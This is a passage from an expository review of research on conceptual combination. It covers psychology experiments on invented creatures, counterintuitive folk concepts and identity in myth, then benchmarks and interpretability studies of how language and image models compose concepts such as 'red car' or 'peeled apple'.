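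The word "animal" in the instructions explains only some of the invented creatures' resemblance to Earth animals. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (1997), Ward and Cynthia Sifonis varied the instructions. Students told to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals varied the number of eyes and legs more than other students did, but kept the symmetry, senses and limbs just as often. Students told to imagine "things" that might live on another planet were more likely to leave out the usual senses and limbs, but 75% of them still included standard senses.

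In one of the 1994 experiments, the creature had to have feathers. Students who said afterwards that they had thought of birds were more likely to add other birdlike features than students who described a different approach. For the students who thought of birds, the feather requirement seems to have changed the base from "animal" to "bird", which brought its own typical features.

Ward's explanation is that people take the path of least resistance. They think of a specific animal, such as a dog, and change it, which is easier than working from the general concept of an animal. Of the 71 students, 45 named at least one Earth animal they had used. People may misremember how they got an idea, but the drawings support these reports. Coders rated the creatures from 1 (identical to an Earth animal) to 7 (completely different), and those drawn by these 45 students averaged 3.2, against 4.3 for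 the rest.

To find out which animals people start from, the researchers had 30 other students list the first 20 animals they could think of. Inventors tended to use the animals that came up often and early in these lists, with a correlation of 0.68. Ratings of how typical each animal was had practically no correlation with its use. So people don't seem to start from prototypes when they invent something, although prototypes explain a good deal about how people judge compounds. The researchers left humans out of these correlations. Only one student listed humans as animals, but 12 of the 71 inventors used them.

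The changes are clearer in an experiment where researchers asked 135 students to invent tools for intelligent aliens. They told about half the students that the aliens had no arms, legs or other appendages. In that group, 72% still relied on Earth tools, compared with 64% of the others, but they altered the tools to suit the aliens. Only 23% included a handle, compared with 73% of the others, and 39% added a mouthpiece, compared with 1%. This is very close to starting from a base and applying a modifier, since the students kept the familiar tool and changed the part that wouldn't work.

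*A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp, 2013) offers another way to explain many of these results. It proposes that people represent a category as a probability distribution over its possible members and invent a new member by drawing a sample from that distribution. Nearly all the animals people know are symmetrical and have eyes, so nearly all the samples would too, even if nobody started from a particular animal such as a dog. Ward's account fits the students' reports better, but the symmetry and the eyes don't favour either account.

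These experiments also do not show how people store a creature after inventing it. A student who invented a creature by giving a dog six legs might later remember it as a single thing rather than as a dog with extra legs.

### Turning one kind of thing into another

Storytellers often make much larger changes than this. In 1985 Michael Kelly and Frank Keil analysed the transformations in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem in which people turn into animals, trees and stones. They wanted to know whether some changes are more natural to imagine than others.

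Kelly and Keil needed a measure of how far apart two kinds of thing are. NHPR's *Learning About The Human Mind, Magically* (2015) explains the hierarchy that Keil and others have studied. Objects include living things, living things include animals, and animals include humans. Each category has properties that make no sense for things outside it. A brick is neither alive nor dead, and a daffodil is neither honest nor dishonest. Kelly and Keil found that transformations became rarer as the distance between the two categories grew. Conscious beings, for example, turned into animals far more often than into lifeless objects.

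This suggests that even in fantasy, people prefer changes that keep much of the base. But the analysis covers one poem, and Ovid took many of his stories from earlier writers, so it is indirect evidence about how people in general invent things.

The direction of a change also affects how interesting people find it. In *Revealing ontological commitments by magic* (2015), the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths asked people how interesting they found different magic tricks. They found turning a vase into a rose more interesting than the reverse, and in general they preferred changes towards life and intelligence. If concepts were vectors, these two changes would have the same length and opposite directions. However, people showed no such preference when they judged how plausible it was for a machine to make the same changes. The preference may therefore reflect what interests people more than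 how far apart they store vases and roses.

### Concepts that violate one expectation

Ghosts and talking animals appear in stories all over the world. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed that such ideas spread because they are *minimally counterintuitive*, meaning they belong to an ordinary category but violate one or two of the expectations for that category. A ghost can pass through walls but otherwise thinks and feels much like a person. *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts* gives the examples of a dog that talks and a statue that weeps. A dog that talks, walks through walls and can be in two places at once violates too many expectations to count as minimal.

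These expectations concern what physical objects, living things and minds are like in general. A gingerbread house is bizarre, but it isn't counterintuitive in Boyer's sense, because gingerbread is solid and someone could build with it. Boyer predicted that people would remember minimally counterintuitive ideas better than ordinary ideas, which are dull, or ideas with many violations, which are hard to imagine.

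Early experiments supported this. In *Spreading non-natural concepts* (2001), Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof had 48 American students read unfamiliar folk stories, and the students recalled the items that violated expectations better than the mundane ones. Another 52 students passed a written story along a chain, and the violations survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre items. In experiments with spoken stories, the advantage remained after three months. Boyer and Charles Ramble, whose participants included people in France, Gabon and Nepal, found that people remembered concepts with too many violations less well.

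Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006), in *Memory and Mystery*, then found the opposite with items that were almost pure bases and modifiers. Students studied lists of ordinary phrases, such as "closing door" and "thirsty cat", and counterintuitive ones, such as "thirsty door" and "closing cat". Each word was equally likely to appear in either kind of phrase, so the choice of words could not explain the result. A few minutes later, students recalled 63% of the ordinary phrases and 54% of the counterintuitive ones. After a week, the figures were 28% and 22%. The researchers later found the same advantage for ordinary items among Itza' Maya villagers in Mexico.

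One proposed explanation is that the earlier experiments had led people to expect something fantastic or to want to tell an interesting story. For example, "a thirsty door" is just an odd phrase in a list, but a story could include a door that won't open until someone gives it a drink.

The percentages in this experiment also don't separate partial recall from complete recall. Students got two points for recalling a whole phrase and one point for recalling either word. If they often remembered the door but forgot that it was thirsty, this would suggest that they could lose the modifier and keep the base.

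Norenzayan and colleagues still think a few violations help people remember a longer text. After a week, students remembered lists best when 5 of the 18 phrases were counterintuitive, although the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers also compared 21 well-known tales by the Brothers Grimm with 21 obscure ones. About three quarters of the tales with two or three counterintuitive elements were well known, compared with about a third of those with fewer or more. The researchers seem to have chosen this range after seeing where the popular tales clustered, so another set of tales might not show such a clear pattern.

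*Counterintuitiveness in Folktales* (Barrett, Burdett and Porter) describes the later memory results as mixed. The memory advantage may exist only for whole stories, or only for concepts within a story, or it may depend on how much people can infer from a concept. *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content* (2016) adds that the effect on memory shrinks as a concept becomes commonly used. If so, we can learn little from this effect about ghosts and unicorns, which most people have known about since childhood.

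Barrett and colleagues also tried to measure how far the inventions in successful stories depart from ordinary things. Their method treats each invention as a base with changes, and each change usually adds one point. For example, a talking horse scores one, and a talking tiger that gives birth to domestic cats scores two. Two coders applied the method to 73 folktales from around the world and found 116 counterintuitive characters and objects. Of these, 108 scored one, seven scored two and one scored three. The most common type was an animal with a human-like mind.

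The inventions in these tales seem to stay close to ordinary categories, but the scoring rules make them look closer than they are. Coders had to choose the simplest description that fitted, so a tree that listens sympathetically and gives advice scores only one point, because a single change (giving it a mind) covers both. Since coders had to treat every invention as a base with changes, low scores can't show that people store inventions that way.

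### A unicorn, a centaur and Superman

A unicorn is a good case for the base-plus-modifier account. By Barrett's rules, its horn would probably score zero, because many animals have horns. But medieval Europeans also believed that a unicorn's horn protected against poison and that only a virgin could catch the animal. Nobody could work out these beliefs from "horse" and "horn", so they belong to the residual.

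Norenzayan and colleagues report that from an early age, people in most cultures think that superficial changes to an animal do not change its species. To them, a horse with a horn glued on would still be a horse. So even for the unicorn's visible feature, the modifier has to be something like "belongs to a species that naturally grows a horn", and a picture can't show the difference between a natural horn and a glued-on one.

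A centaur could be a horse with a human's upper body or a human with a horse's lower body, so it isn't clear which is the base. An engineer who wanted a model to draw the base instead of the centaur would have to choose between a horse and a person.

Barrett's method settles such decisions with rules of convenience. The coders are meant to identify the base by asking what one word people use for the thing, which for a centaur is "centaur". When more than one description is possible, they choose the simplest. They treated a talking skull as an object with a mind because treating it as a human would have meant listing everything the human had lost. These rules make the scores consistent, but they don't show whether people think of a talking skull as an object or as a dead person.

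People might not choose a single base. *The Origin of Selkies* (Turner, 2004) discusses *blending*, a theory Turner developed with Gilles Fauconnier, in which people combine selected parts of two or more ideas into a new one. Selkies, the seals of Scottish and Irish folklore that can take human form, have two obvious sources, as centaurs do. But a horse's head on a man's body has the same two sources as a centaur and is quite different from one, so the concept must also include which parts come from each source and where they go.

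Superman is harder still, because he is an individual with a name, a look and a history. We could describe him as a muscular man with dark hair, a blue suit, a red cape and an S on his chest, who can fly, and most people would know who we meant. But a man at a costume party may fit all of this description except the flying without being Superman, while Clark Kent, the reporter in glasses, is Superman even when he is at his desk and fits hardly any of it.

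A longer list wouldn't solve the problem. A second man with the same suit and powers wouldn't be Superman, and Superman would still be Superman in a redesigned suit. His history identifies him better, but writers have revised that too. In his 1970 lectures, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued similarly that a description can tell us whom an ordinary name refers to without being what the name means.

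Barrett's method works for kinds but can't distinguish individuals. It would give the same code to any two talking wolves, and to Superman and any other man with his powers. Unicorns don't raise this problem, because any animal of the right kind is a unicorn.

A character can even lose the base concept and remain the same individual. Sharrock's *Noua … corpora* discusses what stays the same when Ovid's characters are transformed. Arachne becomes a spider and keeps weaving. Daphne becomes a laurel tree and keeps only her brightness, yet the god Apollo goes on loving her. If Daphne were just "woman" plus modifiers, it would be hard to explain why readers accept that a tree is still Daphne.

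These arguments come from stories and need not count as evidence about memory. They do show that a list of visible features can identify a character without constituting the concept. For a picture, identifying the character may be enough, because a drawing of Superman can't show whether he came from Krypton. Someone who had never heard of Superman could draw a recognisable picture of him from the list.

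## Tests of how models combine concepts in their outputs

Researchers can test models much as psychologists test people. They can ask a language model what a peeled apple is like, or ask an image model for a blue triangle, and grade the result. They can also train a small model from scratch and choose which compounds appear in its training data, which psychologists can't do with people.

### Peeled apples and rotten ones

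*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify how a compound's properties relate to those of its parts. A peeled apple is white, though people don't usually associate white with "peeled" or "apple", so white is an emergent property. A rotten apple is no longer crisp, so crisp is a cancelled property. An apple on a toothpick is still red, so red is inherited from the apple.

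Their dataset has 12,315 entries, each with a phrase, a property and the property's type. 8,201 of the properties are inherited, 2,501 are emergent and 1,613 are cancelled. The researchers found unusual phrases by searching a large body of text for comparisons, such as one between an unstable economy and an apple on a toothpick. They dropped any phrase listed in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to make it harder for models to rely on memory. Language models then proposed and filtered the properties, and human annotators assigned the types.

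The dataset supports three tasks. In the first, a model gets a phrase and must name an emergent or cancelled property. In the second, it gets a base and a property and must find a modifier. For example, given "apple" and "rare", it might answer "a blue apple", since blue things in general aren't rare. In the third, it gets a phrase and a property and must name the property's type.

For the first two tasks, GPT-4o rated how strongly the compound, the base and the modifier each have the property, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is this rating, the score for an emergent property is

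E = max(R(compound) − max(R(base), R(modifier)), 0)

The score for a cancelled property reverses the subtraction. Suppose that "white" gets 0.9 for a peeled apple, 0.3 for an apple and 0.1 for "peeled". The answer "white" then scores 0.6. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of the same pairs, so they seem good enough for comparing models. Multiplied by 100, the average scores were:

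| | Naming an emergent property | Naming a cancelled property | Finding a phrase with an emergent property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Dataset's own answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

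The models lost points on emergent properties mainly because their answers also suited one of the parts. For example, "delicious" is true of an apple on a toothpick, but also of any apple. GPT-4o's answers had an average rating of 83 for the phrase and 44 for the closer of the two parts, compared with 87 and 29 for the dataset's answers.

The students' lead over the models is less clear than it looks. Only five students took part, with one to three taking each test, and the researchers reported the best result, so the comparison probably favors the students too much. When the researchers gave GPT-4o five tries at each question and kept its best answer, it scored 57.8, 72.4 and 38.9, beating the students on all three measures, but this comparison favors GPT-4o too much.

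On the third task, GPT-4o chose the right type 56.4% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It recognised 90% of the emergent properties, but it also labelled 60% of the inherited ones emergent. It was much better at judging whether the phrase had the property (82.6%). GPT-4o could therefore often identify a green apple as healthy without identifying "apple" as the source of that property. This doesn't show how it stores green apples, because a model's account of where a property came from may not match how the model derived it.

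Song and colleagues also proposed improving the answers with a method based on *spreading activation*, a theory of memory in which thinking of one concept brings related ones to mind. The method starts with the two words, collects related concepts from the model or from ConceptNet, discards those with little connection to the original words, and repeats this up to five times. The model then answers with the remaining concepts in its prompt. With ConceptNet, this raised GPT-4o's scores to 45.8, 63.3 and 26.9, and most of the gain came in the first round. The method supplies general knowledge while the model is combining the concepts, which is also when Hampton and Jönsson think people use it.

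An emergent property in this dataset isn't always evidence of a residual. An apple is white inside, so a model could infer the colour of a peeled apple from what it has learned about apples and peeling, without having stored anything about peeled apples. Similarly, "unstable" for an apple on a toothpick follows from the shapes of the two objects.

### Blends by newer models

All six of these models date from 2024. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different test, KOMBINE, which now has results for 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In its blending task, a model has to find an abstract description that fits two unrelated things, such as photosynthesis and bread, and then invent something that combines them. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 invented a "market colony",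 which coordinates through local signals and evolves its own rules of exchange.

On average, the models found a valid description 43.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for 75 people recruited online. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8%. We can't tell how much models have improved on the peeled-apple scores because the tasks and scoring are too different, but current models clearly do at least as well as ordinary people at this kind of combination. The size of their lead is less certain because people got zero for skipped questions and the judges were language models, which agreed with human judgement on 75% of the cases where they were unanimous.

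Once a model had a valid description of what two concepts have in common, it invented something coherent 97.1% of the time, so the hard part was finding that description. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested that photosynthesis and bread share a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by gas exchange, which fits bread but not leaves.

About 37% of the blends shared at least two properties with another model's blend of the same pair of concepts. The models could hardly have memorized the properties of a blend like "market colony", so they must have worked them out, probably from similar knowledge. But a blend, such as a centaur, combines two source concepts, and a model might handle a base plus a modifier, such as "red car", differently.

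### Small elephants and fake legs

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether language models draw correct inferences from adjective-noun phrases. The first test is whether the noun still applies without the adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. The second is whether the adjective still applies when a broader noun replaces the original. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. The third is whether a word that contains the name of a base refers to a kind of that base, as "trenchcoat" does with "coat" but "turncoat" does not.

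The researchers tested twelve versions of older open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Larger versions and versions trained to follow instructions often did worse. Llama 2, for example, got 67% on the coat test with 7 billion parameters and 46% with 13 billion.

Some of these scores probably have little to do with combining concepts. Five of the twelve versions scored exactly 33.33 on the elephant test. On the researchers' measure, a model would get that score by giving the same answer to every question, if half the correct answers were "yes". Three versions also had identical scores on the thief test. Yet classifiers trained on the models' internal signals could predict the right answers better than chance, so the models may have encoded information that they didn't use in their answers.

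"Fake" is harder to combine with a noun than "small", because a fake gun isn't both fake and a gun. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found that language models can generalize such adjectives to new adjective-noun pairs, but don't reproduce the full range of human answers. That range matters because there may be no single right answer. In one story that Llama 3 wrote for the study, a young amputee receives a fake leg with a padded socket. That leg does much of what a real leg does, unlike the fake leg on a shop-window dummy.

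A model might also answer questions about a new phrase without combining its parts. If it has learned that a fake gun isn't a gun, it could give the same answer for a fake pistol because the phrases are so similar. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines this possibility for "fake" and similar adjectives, and *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026) does so for noun compounds.

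The two main accounts of noun compounds each have a difficulty. Gagné and Shoben proposed that people look for the relation between the nouns. But when participants in an earlier study chose from 16 possible relations for 600 English compounds, they agreed unanimously on only two compounds. For a typical compound, they chose more than five different relations between them. The other account uses a single general function to predict a compound's vector from the vectors of its two nouns. This works better for some compounds than for others, and the difference between the predicted vector and the real one is effectively a residual.

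If models combine concepts by analogy, a model could store familiar compounds whole and handle new ones by their similarity to familiar ones. Such a model would pass many tests of combination without storing any concept as a base plus a modifier.

### Giving each colour to the right object

Image models can have trouble with simple prompts even when they handle elaborate ones. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, mention that models from 2022 could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square but failed with a red cube on top of a blue cube. The second prompt requires *attribute binding*, which means giving each attribute to the right object, in this case each color to the right cube.

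One likely source of the trouble is the text encoder. Suppose that it treats a prompt as a *bag of words*, keeping track of which words occur but not of their order, for example by adding up one vector for each word:

f(prompt) = v(word 1) + v(word 2) + … + v(word n)

"A red cube and a blue ball" then has exactly the same encoding as "a blue cube and a red ball", so the rest of the model must treat the two prompts alike. If it draws a red cube and a blue ball with probability p, it is right about the first prompt with probability p and about the second with probability at most 1 − p. Its average accuracy over the two prompts therefore can't exceed one half.

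CLIP, the usual encoder in Stable Diffusion, receives words in order, unlike a literal bag-of-words model. But it was trained to match pictures to captions, and the wrong captions rarely contained the same words as the right one. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, the words in a caption were usually enough to identify the right one, whatever their order, so training put little pressure on CLIP to learn which colour went with which object.

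Errors of this kind are weak evidence about how models store concepts. If a model swaps the two colours, it has apparently retrieved colours and shapes separately and joined them wrongly, which would be surprising if it stored "red cube" as a whole. But when a model drew a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry", the error suggests that it stored the colour with the fruit. A model may therefore store the colours of cubes and strawberries differently, perhaps because cubes come in many colours.

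Newer models are much better at following such prompts. GenEval, a standard benchmark, has 553 prompts, of which 100 test colour binding and the rest test things like counting and position. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores on it have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. These are overall scores, so a model could reach 0.90 while failing more than half of the binding prompts if it were perfect at everything else. Some developers also train on prompts in GenEval's format, as *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes, and this may account for part of the improvement. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark that covers the binding of colours, shapes and textures, still lists binding with several objects as something image models struggle with.

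Hu and colleagues wrote 801 much harder prompts. None of their nine categories is specifically for binding, but one covers scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. As with the yellow strawberry, the model has to override what usually goes together. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the image models, met every requirement for 27.8% of the prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0%, which rose to 33.0% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, scored 38.4%. The researchers chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the low scores don't mean that these models would fail with a yellow strawberry. The improvement from rewriting shows that GPT-Image-2.5 could draw some of the scenes it had failed to produce from the original prompts.

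### Training a model without some of the compounds

Nobody knows everything in the training data of a large image model, so it is hard to tell whether the model combined two concepts itself or saw them together in training. Yellow strawberries exist, for example, and the model may well have seen one. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on simple shapes and withholding some combinations from the training data.

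In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa and colleagues report that a model's success with a compound behaves like the product of its success with each attribute. If the errors are independent, a model that gets shape, colour and size right half the time each will get all three right about one time in eight. At 90% each, it will get all three right 73% of the time. The ability to draw new compounds can therefore seem to appear suddenly, although the model has been improving at each attribute all along.

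In their later experiment, Park and colleagues withheld one combination, small blue circles, from the training data. Early in training, a model prompted for a small blue circle drew something closer to one of the three kinds of circle it had seen. Which kind it drew depended on whether colour or size changed the pixels more, and the model also learned the more visible attribute faster. Later in training, its outputs shifted quite abruptly towards what the prompt described.

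Three methods of getting small blue circles from the model began to work at about the time of the turn, before ordinary prompts worked reliably. None of them worked earlier. In the first, the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals. In the second, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, making it slightly bluer than any real request. In the third, they took the part of the network that reads the prompt from the end of a successful training run and put it into earlier versions of the model. It seems that by the turn the model had already learned to combine size with colour, and spent the remaining steps learning to connect the prompt to that ability.

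Leaving the word "red" out of half the captions for red triangles widened the gap between exaggerated and ordinary prompts. Exaggerated prompts produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of the five runs after 2,000. A model that draws a red strawberry in response to "yellow strawberry" may therefore have a usable concept of yellow that the prompt fails to apply, which makes the red strawberry weaker evidence of overlapping storage than it seemed.

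In the experiment with faces, the model eventually learned to draw an unseen combination of gender and smiling from a prompt. When prompted for women in hats, it kept drawing something closer to women without hats, even though adjusting its signals began to work after about 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues' design made composition easier than it is for most concepts. In the main experiments, the prompt was a list of numbers that gave the colour and size separately, whereas the word "unicorn" doesn't separate the horse from the horn. The attributes were also independent. Any circle could be red or blue, but a unicorn's horn has to grow from a particular place on a particular kind of head. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts often involve hierarchies and relations, which their shapes don't.

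Even with this simple design, drawing a withheld compound shows that the model can compose, but not that it composes the compounds it saw in training. The model saw 2,048 pictures of large red circles, and it may have kept a separate representation of them after it learned to handle size and colour independently. People seem to do something similar with the concept "pet bird", which they remember but could also work out from "pet" and "bird".

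A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have the parts but need a different prompt to combine them. Researchers could learn more by damaging "red" inside one of these small models after training and then asking it for a large red circle. If the model could still draw red circles but could no longer make a new shape red, it would probably be storing the familiar red circles as wholes.

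## Studies of concepts inside models

Researchers can compare a model's vector for "red car" with its vectors for "red" and "car", break its internal signals into simpler pieces, or search for the weights that a concept depends on. These tools can introduce structure that the model didn't learn, though they seem more direct than grading the model's pictures. Researchers can check for this by applying the same tool to an untrained network, which has learned nothing about cars. They can also change what the tool found and see whether the model's behavior changes, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use, as the adjective tests by Dhar and colleagues suggested.

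### Whether "red car" is "red" plus "car"

An encoder's vector for the single word "red" may differ from what "red" contributes to a phrase. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, therefore estimated the parts from the compounds. They averaged the vectors of many phrases containing "red" to get one vector for the colour, and did the same for each object. They call these averages *ideal words*. If u₀ is the average of all the phrases, then

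u_red = (average of the red phrases) − u₀

u_car = (average of the car phrases) − u₀

r = u(red car) − (u₀ + u_red + u_car)

The last line gives the residual. To score a whole set of compounds, they square the length of each residual and take the average.

A made-up example shows how to read such a score. Suppose that each vector is a single number:

| | Car | House |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 6 |
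| Green | 5 | 7 |

The value for "green house" is 7, perhaps because the encoder associates the phrase with greenhouses. A value of 3 would make the table perfectly additive. The overall average is 6.5, the effect of "green" is −0.5 and the effect of "house" is 0, so the predicted value for "green house" is 6 and its residual is only 1. The other three phrases are ordinary, but they also get residuals of 1 or −1, because averaging spreads the single deviation of 4 across the whole table. With five colours and four objects, the same deviation would leave "green house" with a residual of 2.4. A compound's measured residual therefore depends partly on which other compounds the researchers included.

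Trager and colleagues tested CLIP's text encoder on two sets of phrases. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 nouns, and UT Zappos combines 16 descriptions with 12 kinds of shoe. They also tested an encoder with random weights.

| | Average squared residual | Average squared distance between two compounds |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, trained | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| MIT-States, untrained | 0.04 | 0.10 |
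| UT Zappos, trained | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| UT Zappos, untrained | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Training reduces the residual from 40% to 29% of the distance between compounds on the first set, and from 71% to 28% on the second. But the untrained encoder already looks partly additive because "red car" and "red house" share a word. "King", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" share no words and form a regular pattern only in the trained encoder, which is better evidence of learning.

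The researchers also tried the sums in Stable Diffusion. In the prompt "a photo of a green house", "house" affected the meaning of "green". When they replaced the prompt's vectors with the sum u₀ + u_green + u_house, the model drew green houses. The residual seems to encode the meaning "greenhouse", and removing it leaves a plain compound of colour and object, as in the example with arrows. This is an intervention, though the evidence is a handful of pictures. Sums that included a setting worked for "on the beach" but failed for "in a volcano". Sets of phrases that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", had larger residuals, as expected.

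### What the residual is for

If an encoder represented each compound as the exact sum of its parts, it would be a bag of words, with no record of which colour belongs to which object. Any information CLIP encodes about binding must therefore be in the residual, the part of the embedding that the sum doesn't capture.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured how well CLIP's vectors for objects in two-object scenes fit a sum of attributes such as colour and shape. After allowing for each object's position in the scene, the sums explained 90% of the variation in the text vectors (R² = 0.90) and 83% in the image vectors. For untrained encoders, the figures were 80% and 57%. Sums therefore explain most of the variation in CLIP's vectors, but much of the fit in the text encoder is there before any training.

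The researchers then subtracted the attribute vectors from CLIP's vectors for whole scenes and trained simple classifiers on what was left. For images, accuracy at identifying single attributes fell from 94% to 5%, while accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. When the researchers subtracted the whole-object vectors, the classifiers could identify neither. So the small residual left after removing the attributes is enough to identify the whole object. With an untrained image encoder, whole-object accuracy was lower but also fell only slightly, from 71% to 66%, so this ability doesn't come entirely from training.

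Uselis and colleagues next asked whether the residual follows a rule. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of attributes, then tested it on objects it had not seen. The predicted image vectors gave the right attributes in most cases but never identified more than 20% of the objects. If CLIP has a general rule for joining a colour to a shape, this network did not learn it. They conclude that CLIP has effectively memorised its compounds one by one.

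Small models that they trained from scratch did learn a rule. With enough training examples, these models could bind attributes in objects they had never seen, and a formula with products described them well. For one object, it has roughly the form

R(red cube) = u_red + u_cube + v_red × v_cube

where × multiplies matching coordinates. The best version also multiplied in the attributes of the other object in the scene. Such a model has a residual for every compound but doesn't need to store any of them separately, because it can compute each one from the parts. This matters for erasure. In CLIP there may be something particular to "red cube" that an engineer could remove, but in the small models removing it would mean changing a rule that every other compound also uses.

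Adding vectors for whole objects does not always work either. Uselis and colleagues replaced one object in CLIP's vector for a scene by subtracting that object's vector and adding another's, and the edited vector matched the intended scene almost every time. But *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports poor results from searching for pictures with the average of several objects' text vectors, such as the one for "large red rubber sphere". Each vector worked very well alone, but the average had a success rate of 9.4% within the first ten results, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP.

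### Phrases in language models

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, looked for the same kind of structure in 823,000 English phrases and four small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They fitted

r(phrase) = α₁ r(left part) + α₂ r(right part) + β

with the same α₁, α₂ and β for every phrase. For "green eggs and ham", BERT's vector was roughly 12 times the one for "green eggs" plus 20 times the one for "and ham", plus β. Almost any prediction looks good in these models, because all their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers therefore checked that the prediction was closer to the right phrase than to a random one.

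They then had people rate about a thousand phrases, from idioms such as "devil's advocate" to ordinary phrases with the same grammar, by how much of each phrase's meaning came from its parts. The ratings mostly did not match the models' residuals. A phrase's vector can therefore be close to the sum of its parts' vectors even when its meaning does not come from those parts. This agrees with *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020), which found that models of that period strongly encoded the words in a phrase but showed little sign of sophisticated composition.

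Names were a partial exception, with larger residuals than other phrases in most of the models. In one model, "Alexander Hamilton" was among the hardest names to predict from its parts and "Dr. Volgelstein" among the easiest. The model's training data presumably included a great deal about Hamilton that can't be inferred from "Alexander".

Addition also works fairly well in newer models that turn text into vectors for search. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared several vectors with the one for "red ball" in models from Google and Mistral. "Red-colored ball" was the closest, then the sum of "red" and "ball", then sentences such as "ball is red-colored", then either word alone. Since the close paraphrase was nearer than the sum, the sum leaves something out. In OpenAI's model, the sum had no clear lead over the sentences.

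A stricter test is to predict a compound that was not used to estimate its parts. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) did this for words, sentences and knowledge graphs, and found that sums could often predict new combinations of attributes, with some consistent failures. In the transformers it tested, additivity was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell in the last one, so whether a model appears to add its concepts can depend on the layer.

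### Categories within categories

A language model might also store "dog" as "mammal" plus whatever distinguishes dogs from other mammals. In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues (a different group from the one that trained models on red triangles) proposed a geometric test for this. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) writes the condition as

(v_child − v_parent) · v_parent = 0

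In the most convenient form of the base-plus-modifier account, the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "mammal" should be at right angles to the "mammal" vector, so that making a concept more specific does not change the general one.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found that the condition held closely for pairs of concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. The average cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.72 between a child and its parent and about 0 between the parent and the difference. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, projecting out "dog" would then leave "mammal" with only 69% of its length, while projecting out just the difference would leave "mammal" intact.

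The right angle may be weak evidence of how a model uses categories, though. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) built vectors only from how often words appear near each other and found the same right angles for true parent-child pairs. The right angles disappeared when the researchers assigned parents at random, so the pattern reflects real categories. But a model could acquire it from word statistics without any mechanism that applies modifiers to bases.

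The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested two language models on 120 pairs of mathematical structures in which one is a special case of the other. If the pattern held, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference (the special case's vector minus the parent's) would be 0. It was about −0.67, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. Two vectors of equal length at right angles to each other would give −0.71, so a structure and its parent were about as separate as two unrelated concepts. These vectors don't show relations such as every ring being a group under addition, though the models may have learned them.

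*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for a parent concept, such as "part of Asia", by averaging over examples of its members, and describes the result as a prototype. This prototype partly reflects the researchers' choice of method, because they can compute the average whether or not the model uses it.

### From a description to a word

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task to test whether a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" leads a language model to a single stored concept, "moon". They gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, and recorded both its answer and the internal vector from which it predicted the answer.

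The model gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24. In one test, the researchers put the description they were about to ask about into the prompt, paired with a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just matching descriptions to words by rote. Scrambling the words in a description made the answers worse, so the model was also using their order.

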